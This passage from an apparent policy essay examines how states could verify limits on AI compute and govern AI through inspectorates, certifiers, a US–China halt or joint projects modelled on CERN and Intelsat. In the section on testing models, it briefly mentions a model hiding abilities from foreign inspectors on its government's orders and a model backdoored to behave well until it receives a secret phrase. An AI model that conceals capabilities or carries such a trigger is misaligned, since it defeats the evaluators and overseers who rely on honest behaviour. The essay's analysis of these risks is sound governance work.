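4. Owners report every sale, move and scrapped chip, and inspectors investigate any that are missing.

This is close to how safeguards keep track of nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable today, but they take a lot of labour and inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. Inspections are also the most popular method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven rely on inspectors and only four use monitoring devices in or near the chips.

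A registry misses chips that nobody declared. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale despite US export controls. It examines a possible remedy, having chips help verify their own location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away by cable. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that a smuggler who extracts the key can have another machine reply in the chip's place.

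### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. One way is to monitor how much data passes between the chips, because training a large model requires thousands of them to repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a user takes a few kilobytes.

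A network tap is a device on the cables that copies this traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records everything entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later check it against what the operator declared. The design is still only an outline. Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors keep the connections among 128 chips fast but limit the group's connection to the outside, so that the group can answer users but not efficiently join a larger training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology. The method would become less reliable if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

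Inspectors can also measure electricity inside the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including while the chip was secretly used to train a model when it was supposed to be serving users. This kind of check compares the current with a reference recording of honest work, so a cheater could defeat it unnoticed by tampering with the reference. A state could also write software that disguises training as other work. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to classify work from power use alone when a state is trying to deceive inspectors.

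Repeating part of the training gives stronger evidence. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. An auditor picks two consecutive copies at random and uses the declared code and data to repeat the training from the first to the second. If the result doesn't match the second copy, the declaration is wrong or the records are faulty. Because the auditor handles the model itself, this has to happen in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak.

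Auditors can repeat a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If 1% of the segments are illicit, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the work. But if only 0.1% of the segments are illicit, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% takes nearly 3,000.

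False alarms complicate verification because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an honest segment may not match exactly when someone reruns it. If 1% of honest segments fail the check, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms along with about three real violations. The accused government would say that all six were rounding errors.

The sampling calculation also assumes that the checks cover all the work. If the developer does the illicit training on chips missing from the records, every declared segment can be accurate, and the auditor will find nothing no matter how many it checks.

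Within a known data centre, inspectors can limit this problem by accounting for the chips' time. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, that is 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, the missing 200,000 are enough, at the H100's speed, for about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is 3% of a 10^25 limit, so this data centre could not have broken the limit that month. But 35 such data centres could break it by pooling their missing hours.

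Some people want to verify the purpose of computing as well as its amount. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI companies to report how much of their computing goes to developing better AI, to safety research and to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. The company logs who ran each job, on which chips, for how long and with what code. AI systems and people then classify the jobs by purpose. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing used to develop more capable AI from 66% to 20%.

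Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat. They estimate that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. Auditors could then detect a company that ignored the slowdown, but not one that broke the rules slightly.

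### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

Some AI chips already have security features that let an outsider confirm which software they are running. Engineers could extend these features so that a chip keeps a protected log of its work, or stops after a certain number of operations unless it receives a new licence.

Baker and colleagues think secure features built into chips could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method. But the inspecting country would have to trust a chip that its rival owns, could take apart, and may have designed or made. Older chips without these features might need replacing.

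The alternative is to attach a separate processor to an existing chip and put both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it talks to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

### Whistleblowers and spies

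Countries could detect secret AI projects without special devices by paying and protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff or relying on their spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. A government that could use obedient AI for most of its research would need far fewer people, so whistleblowers would become less useful just as secret projects became more dangerous.

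### How close are these methods to being usable?

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power estimates | Large data centres and their rough size | Small sites; what the chips do | Usable now |
| Chip registry and inspections | Where declared chips are | Undeclared chips; activity between visits | Usable now, with many inspectors |
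| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips appear to be training a model | Well-disguised training | Prototypes |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work is genuine | Undeclared work | Pilots |
| Features in or attached to chips | A detailed record, or a hard limit | Chips without them; successful tampering | Basic versions exist; not secure against a state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possibly any violation | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, reliability unknown |

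*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The paper made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split training among many small data centres with little loss and that armies and spy agencies would use the same systems. Its approach requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results.

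Some of that effort has begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes the small group of engineers involved. One company, Amodo, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. Chinese and Western researchers have started to discuss verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries would accept.

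People disagree about whether governments need to wait for this work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside a laboratory's staff, with access to its records, hardware and employees, could make a secret training run very hard to hide. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks the technical tools are not ready and that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres.

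Both could be right, because they make different assumptions about what governments would give up for verification. Other countries could already verify a great deal if a government let foreigners read everything in its laboratories, or if it turned its chips off, since a data centre that uses no electricity isn't training anything. But the government would lose its secrets in the first case and its AI services in the second. Better technology would mainly let governments avoid both losses, which is important because the United States and China would probably refuse to accept either.

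One compromise is to let data centres run approved models but not train new ones. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) explains that this is probably easier to check than a limit on the size of training runs, though it would stop all training. She worries that researchers will put too much effort into verifying this kind of limit.

### Better algorithms, older chips and hidden sites

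All these methods measure computing power, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If efficiency doubled every year (an illustrative rate), 5,000 hidden chips could do three years from now what 40,000 can do today. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites to give the same assurance.

Governments could try to restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training runs for new methods, but acknowledges that inspectors can review only runs on monitored chips. A secret data centre could both discover a better method and use it. Lifland warns that if governments delay only the big training runs and let research continue, unused improvements would pile up, and AI could advance very suddenly when training resumed. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computing power for each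 answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Existing chips are a more temporary problem. Buyers around the world already own huge numbers of them, and the records of who has them are incomplete. Inspectors could fit monitoring devices to the ones they find. The rest will wear out and fall behind newer chips, though better algorithms will keep them useful for longer.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. In the earlier illustration, with control solved, inspectors needed a 70% chance of catching a cheat. If a state has a 40% chance of keeping a secret data centre hidden, inspectors have at most a 60% chance of catching it, however carefully they check the declared sites. Money would then be better spent on finding chips than on re-running more segments. Heavier penalties would also help, because they lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

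The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, raises a more basic objection (NIPP 2026). It says the United States and China both make a "category error" when they treat AI like a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This goes too far as an argument against verification, since inspectors can count chips and factories. But NIPP is right that inspectors would learn little from the count about what a country does with them.

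### What is the AI for, and whose orders does it obey?

Suppose a government owns as many chips as a treaty allows, trains nothing above the limit and runs only an approved model. In January it uses the model to book hospital appointments, and in February the interior ministry has the model read every citizen's messages and list likely protesters. Every method above would give the same result in both months, because the chips, the model and perhaps the amount of electricity used are the same.

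A uranium sample gives nuclear inspectors some evidence of a government's intentions, but no measurement of a chip gives similar evidence. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%.

Researchers have proposed some methods that come closer to checking how AI is used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove which model produced an answer. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it. This would stop an operator from secretly replacing an approved model with another one, at least for answers that come with a proof. But the proof doesn't show who asked the question or what they did with the answer, so a list of dissidents produced by an approved model would also have a valid proof.

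Inspectors could also test a model for dangerous behaviour, then confirm that the operator is using the same model. Scher and Thiergart describe how secure hardware could let inspectors run these tests without seeing the model's weights. They also warn that the science of testing AI is at an early stage. Solving alignment might make the tests less reliable, because an obedient model would hide an ability from foreign inspectors if its government told it to. Someone could also train a model to behave well until it received a secret phrase.

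Scher and Thiergart also suggested that countries agree on principles that every advanced AI must follow, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement. They thought this might be extremely difficult for future systems because it is close to the alignment problem. Solving alignment would largely remove that obstacle, but inspectors would still have to confirm that every copy followed the principles and that nobody had secretly retrained one. The two governments would also have to agree on the principles. They might agree on "do not attack the other country's nuclear forces", but China is unlikely to accept a rule against censoring its citizens.

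Auditors could learn more from records of what people ask the AI to do. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose include transcripts, except for customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. Armies and intelligence agencies, the users that other countries and citizens have most reason to worry about, would surely demand the same exemption.

Harack and colleagues think countries today have very limited means of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, the clearest case of harmful use, and would still have only limited means after five years of work. Drones are small and mobile, and no army wants foreigners to inspect its software. A country could also pass an inspection and then update the software the next day.

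Verification is therefore best suited to preventing one state from dominating others by secretly building far more powerful AI. It could sometimes help against the other abuses. For example, a registry might reveal that a general or a company had assembled an unauthorised data centre. But no one can reliably show that an AI system will obey a court rather than a president. Foreign inspectors would also report to governments, which are often the abusers.

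Verification could even make abuse easier because, as Baker and colleagues warn, it can concentrate information and power. A government that knows where every AI chip is also knows which ones belong to newspapers and opposition parties, and if the chips need licences to run, it may be able to switch them off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Detailed plans for verification can easily neglect this question of who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of one plan for an agreement between the United States and China, objects that the plan explains at length how to make all computing visible to governments but has no procedures for deciding what to do next.

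## Could an international agency license and inspect advanced AI?

Chip counts and network taps produce evidence, but somebody still has to write the rules, judge whether a country has broken them and decide how to respond. In 2023 the Pope, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several AI companies and academics suggested an international agency for this, usually with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind, but few of them explained how it would work.

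More detailed proposals followed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an inspectorate that checks companies and data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators oversee companies and an international body check the regulators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to stop the most advanced development altogether.

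| | Inspectorate | Certifier of regulators | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US allies, probably without China | Any state that wants to trade in AI | The US and China, then as many others as possible |
| Powers | Sets safety standards; audits developers and data centres | Sets minimum standards; audits national regulators | Bans large training runs; monitors chips; restricts research |
| Voting | The IAEA's board is a possible model: 35 countries, mostly simple majorities | Several options, including weighted votes and reserved seats | A council that starts with two members |
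| What triggers action | A country that falls short of the standards | A regulator that fails its audit | A banned training run, hidden chips or forbidden research |
| Penalty | No more advanced chips | No trade in AI or in goods that depend on it | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

### An inspectorate with a chip embargo behind it

Belfield wants his agency to grow slowly. Several governments already have institutes that test AI models. These institutes would agree on testing methods, which would become international standards. The agency would then check that companies had published what they promised, monitor chips remotely and eventually send auditors into data centres. It would focus on training runs above roughly 10^26 operations, which only a handful of companies can afford. The IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power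 reactors, and its members took about thirteen years to agree on a model for full inspections.

Because the IAEA can't punish violations itself, Belfield would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Countries that produce the best AI chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any country the agency had not cleared. Few governments would need to take part, because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. By comparison, each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country could not easily get around the agreement by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years.

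The problem is that Belfield expects the agency to include American allies but not China, because of the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese anger about export controls and American fear of espionage. Inspectors would then never visit the laboratories that most worry the US government, and China would see a group of its rivals deciding who may buy chips. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That is a fair defence against the charge that the agreement would make things worse. But to regain access, China would have to accept inspections by an agency it had no part in designing, and Chinese buyers are already learning to do without American chips.

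Belfield also built on an American executive order that required companies to notify the government of very large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Certifying the regulators

Trager and colleagues took their idea partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground any airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however, can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have similar rules. Shipping works in much the same way, because ports can detain or turn away ships from countries with poor records.

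The AI version would be an International AI Organization that certifies countries. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, every company that trains such models and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

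The cleverest part is an optional rule requiring a country to write these trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a cheat usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave that to another. Under this rule, the bans would take effect unless governments acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others might follow until little remained of the arrangement.

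Their third model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group Wagman once chaired, shows how far such a system can get without a treaty. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. It checks on them through peer review:

1. Officials from other countries read the country's laws and grade them against each recommendation.
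2. They visit for about two weeks, interview police, judges and bankers, and grade the country on 11 practical outcomes, such as whether launderers go to prison.
3. The members discuss the draft report and adopt it by consensus.
4. A country with bad grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, FATF puts it on a "grey list" and agrees a plan with deadlines.
5. The worst cases go on a "black list". FATF tells its members to make their banks take extra care with these countries and, for some of them, to restrict financial dealings.

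Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that being on FATF's grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, as banks and investors grow wary. Governments therefore change their laws, and the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries outlawed terrorist financing sooner than others. Pakistan's courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism while the country was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. By FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

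It is much less clear that money laundering has fallen. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and later estimates for Europe are only a little higher. Certifying AI regulators could similarly lead to excellent laws in most countries but little change in what people do with AI.

FATF also treats powerful countries leniently. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but the United States has never been on either list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet didn't list Russia over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. This leniency would matter more for AI, where the United States and China most need checking, than it does for money laundering, where small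 havens do much of the damage.

Some governments have used the reviews as an excuse for repression. After a critical FATF report, Turkey passed a law in December 2020 that let the interior ministry suspend charity leaders facing terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors often bring against critics of the government. Similarly, if an AI certifier required governments to have strong powers over data centres, a government could use that requirement as an excuse to shut down an opposition newspaper's servers.

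### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Trager and colleagues suggested a licence at 10^24, and Belfield focuses on a level a hundred times higher. Some existing models needed more than 10^24 operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24.

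Governments would find existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would pass the lower threshold in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the upper one.

Better algorithms would quickly shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22 (10^24 / 3^4), and the 16 chips could train it in about 22 days. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose AI, though work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Inspectors would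 interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting what scientists may study is normally a bad idea. *Article IX*, a commentary on a companion draft, raises the possibility of a harsher measure, treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

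Enforcement would start with diplomacy, export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means, though the draft agreement has a procedure for settling disputes before they take that step. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries could stay out of, the measures would also apply to countries that never signed. This is because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

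The draft illustrates what governments could sign, and its companion, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, presents many of the numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will does not exist, and they offer a staged version that begins with confidence-building measures.

### Would any of this work?

Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and don't agree about AI today. Belfield replies that the agency's own tests would supply the missing evidence. A test can show whether a model helps amateurs make a virus, and most governments will be alarmed if it does. They may react differently to a test showing that a model can plan a successful invasion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the United States, China and others are investing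 so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. More evidence of that power would not deter them. Scher and colleagues answer doubters by pointing to the risk of extinction, arguing that even a 10% chance should be enough to make leaders act. That argument is strong now but would weaken once engineers had solved control.

A great power could also block an agency that tried to restrain it. Trager and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the Security Council out. Each certified country closes its own market, so there is no single decision to veto. This should work well against a small country, but it is harder to imagine Germany or Japan cutting their hospitals and banks off from American AI because the American regulator had failed an audit. The halt instead gives the two strongest countries the main say from the start. That is more realistic, though nobody else can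 make either of them comply.

A serious objection to an international agency is that AI could advance faster than governments can agree on inspections. The IAEA's members took thirteen years to agree on full inspections. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the operations needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in that time. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments agree on the structure within six months of a summit and work out the standards afterwards. They also point out that an organization of this kind doesn't need a treaty, and FATF never had one. These are good ways to found an agency quickly, but they would do less to get rivals to admit its inspectors sooner.

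Industry can also capture regulators, who depend on companies because the companies know far more about their models. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA, one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. An international audit of regulators might easily have rated the FAA highly. It helped in the end that other countries could act on their own. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The MAX case is a good argument for letting countries run their own checks alongside the international ones, as Trager and colleagues propose.

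### Keeping the agency out of one government's hands

A great power could use a strong agency for its own ends. This happened on a small scale in the 1990s, when American intelligence officers used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Many of the inspectors were on loan from their own governments, and when the UN set up a new inspectorate in 1999, it employed the staff itself. Trager and colleagues would reduce the temptation to spy through an agency by leaving companies' secrets with national regulators, but whoever writes the international standards would still need to know roughly what the best models can do.

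Who sits on the board matters even more. The IAEA reserves seats for whichever ten countries are currently most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They also mention permanent seats, votes weighted by national income and decisions by consensus. All of these give more influence to strong countries, which might otherwise refuse to join, but they also make it easier for those countries to misuse the agency.

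Requiring more votes for a decision makes the agency harder to take over but easier to paralyse. Suppose the board has 12 members and a decision takes 7 votes. Any 7 members can then turn the agency against the other 5, and any 6 can block it. If a decision takes 10 votes, a hostile bloc needs 10 members to take over, but any 3 members can block. In general, if a decision takes k votes out of n, k members can take over the agency and n − k + 1 can paralyse it, so no value of k prevents both.

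The board could use different rules for different decisions. An inspection does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it could go ahead unless 10 members voted to stop it, much like the challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Raising the limit on training, or exempting one country from it, could give somebody a decisive advantage, so it should require 10 votes in favour. Switching off a country's chips is the hardest case, because it could stop a coup or cripple a rival. Seven votes might be enough for an emergency shutdown order that lapsed after two weeks unless 10 members renewed it.

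These numbers matter little if members don't vote independently. A great power with six reliable allies controls a simple majority on a board of 12. The board could require separate majorities among the countries with advanced AI and those without it, as the ozone treaty does for developed and developing countries. The chips should also require keys from several members before the agency can switch them off. Belfield lists this kind of shared control among the possible features of future chips.

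By this standard, the two-member council in the proposed halt is a weak design. If each member can block the other, neither can use the council alone, but the two could still agree to exempt themselves and enforce the ban on everyone else. Scher and colleagues say the council could grow, and that starting small would let it change the rules quickly. Other countries would be wise to ask for seats on the council before they hand over their chips.

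Even a balanced board of governments would mainly protect governments' interests. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, partly to stop industry from taking over. An AI agency could similarly give one chamber to judges, unions and civil liberties groups. China would probably object, and other governments might too.

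### Where governments stood in late 2026

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He said they could begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. In September he had warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails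 for AI* (2026). That same month, Trump and a group of technology executives agreed on a voluntary code.

On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert each other to serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could be useful, and such a group could grow into a certifier, but for now six countries are too small a market to threaten anyone with a trade ban.

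Martin and Kelly (2026), both law professors, go further and argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), describes a system in which governments could constrain, verify and audit both the development and the deployment of AI. Covering deployment is an advantage because abuses of power happen when people use a system. Mutual restraint does seem rational for evenly matched rivals who can detect cheating, but in the earlier illustration it stopped being rational when one state was confident of winning. Neither government has accepted the argument so far.

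### Which abuses would the agency stop?

The kind of certification that Trager and colleagues propose might not prevent any of the four abuses. It covers only civilian AI, so it exempts the armies and intelligence agencies that a government would use to dominate its neighbours or watch its citizens. The owner of a civilian model could also use it to manipulate the legislature that oversees the regulator, even if the model passed every safety test, came from a licensed company and ran in a secure data centre. A licence gives officials some power over a company, but not if the company has captured the government and, with it, the regulator.

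The certifier could adopt political standards, such as requiring that no single official can secretly change a government model's instructions and that courts can read the model's records. FATF's reviews show that outsiders can grade how institutions work in practice as well as the laws themselves. A worldwide body would never agree on such standards, but a club of democracies might, and it could refuse to sell advanced AI to members that failed to meet them. This would protect the citizens of those democracies but would not help most of the people who already live under repressive governments.

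Belfield's inspectorate would do more to prevent domination among its members, because it would know who was training which AI systems. If China did not join, however, one side could end up using the inspectorate against the other in the rivalry it was meant to calm.

The halt is the only one of these designs that addresses all four abuses, because no general, company or foreign state can seize power with a superintelligence that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their plan would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without a halt, control over superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people. The comparison favours a halt if superintelligence is close. But the halt leaves existing models in use, and a security ministry can already do a great deal of damage with them.

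Its protection also lasts only as long as the limit, and the conditions for lifting the limit are mostly technical. Scher and colleagues want a long record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders "may also wish", they add, to require progress on other problems, including the concentration of power. That last condition is essential to solving the political problem, because if governments lifted the ban as soon as alignment worked, they would permit superintelligence just when it would obey whoever held it. They would need to write the political conditions into the agreement at the start, because once alignment is solved, the country that expects to build superintelligence first will have little reason to accept them.

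## Could states build and own advanced AI together?

In a joint project, several governments would fund one programme to build advanced AI, own the result together and decide together how to use it, much as the Baruch Plan proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Rivals with a stake in the same project would have less reason to race, and no government would command the AI alone. The leading country would also keep a large share of what it expects to win, whereas under a halt on superintelligence it would have to give that up.

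A joint project can attract a leading state that expects to win the race by dividing the benefits unequally, which is harder to do with a freeze. In the earlier illustration, a state that is 90% sure of winning an open race expects 7 from it, so it refuses a freeze worth 3 but might join a project that gave it a share worth 8. Its rival, with a 10% chance of gaining 10 and a 90% chance of losing 20, expects −17 from the race and would accept a share worth 3.

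The partners would still need inspectors, because either could also run a secret national project. With the earlier payoffs for cheating, a 20% chance of detection would deter the partner whose share is worth 8, but deterring the junior partner would still take a 70% chance.

Cost is another reason for states to build advanced AI together. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run might need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which few governments could afford alone.

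### CERN

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* describes two aims: to stop scientists from leaving for America and to help unite Europe after the war. The founders also wanted to share the rising cost of equipment for nuclear physics.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Each member has one vote on the governing council. A simple majority settles most questions, but approving a new programme or appointing the director-general requires votes from two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires votes from all of them. The staff may not accept instructions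 from any government.

CERN's members pay according to national income. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, out of a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. The 13 smallest contributors are a majority of the 25 members but pay only about 12.5%. To protect the large contributors, most finance committee decisions also need support from members that pay 51% of the contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Greece could block a decision together, because the other 21 members pay only 50.5%.

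A large contributor can also refuse to pay for a new project. In 2024 Germany said it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion share of CERN's next accelerator, which would cost about €16 billion, as Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation* reports. CERN's council hopes to decide on the accelerator by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

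CERN's rules suit a laboratory whose discoveries can't be used to overpower anyone. If an AI project published its model weights, every government and criminal group with enough chips could run the model. The United States is also unlikely to accept a vote equal to Estonia's on what to do with a superintelligence.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how slow a joint project can be. Its seven partners, including the United States, China and Russia, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016. In 2024 the project put off the start of research until 2034. The estimated cost of construction has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. One reason is that the partners mostly contribute parts instead of money, so that their own industries learn to make them. Parts made on three continents then have to fit together. Fusion research can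 tolerate an 18-year delay, but a joint AI project might be useless if it fell even two years behind an outside rival.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, was both a treaty organisation and a business. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends it as a model for AI. Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites.

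In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. One aim was to stop AT&T, which handled nearly all American international calls, from building a satellite monopoly that served only rich countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members provided the capital and received a return on it, satellite service and free access to the technology.

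Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. Because Americans made the most international calls, the United States began with about 60%. The interim agreements limited its control in some ways and protected it in others:

- The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree.
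- For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it forever.
- Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% of the votes in total, which kept the American share just above half.

In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. COMSAT managed the network, which had its first satellite in orbit by April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

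In return for this early control, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the network. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979, and each country got one vote in a new assembly. The agreements also made it easier for members to set up regional networks. These networks and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

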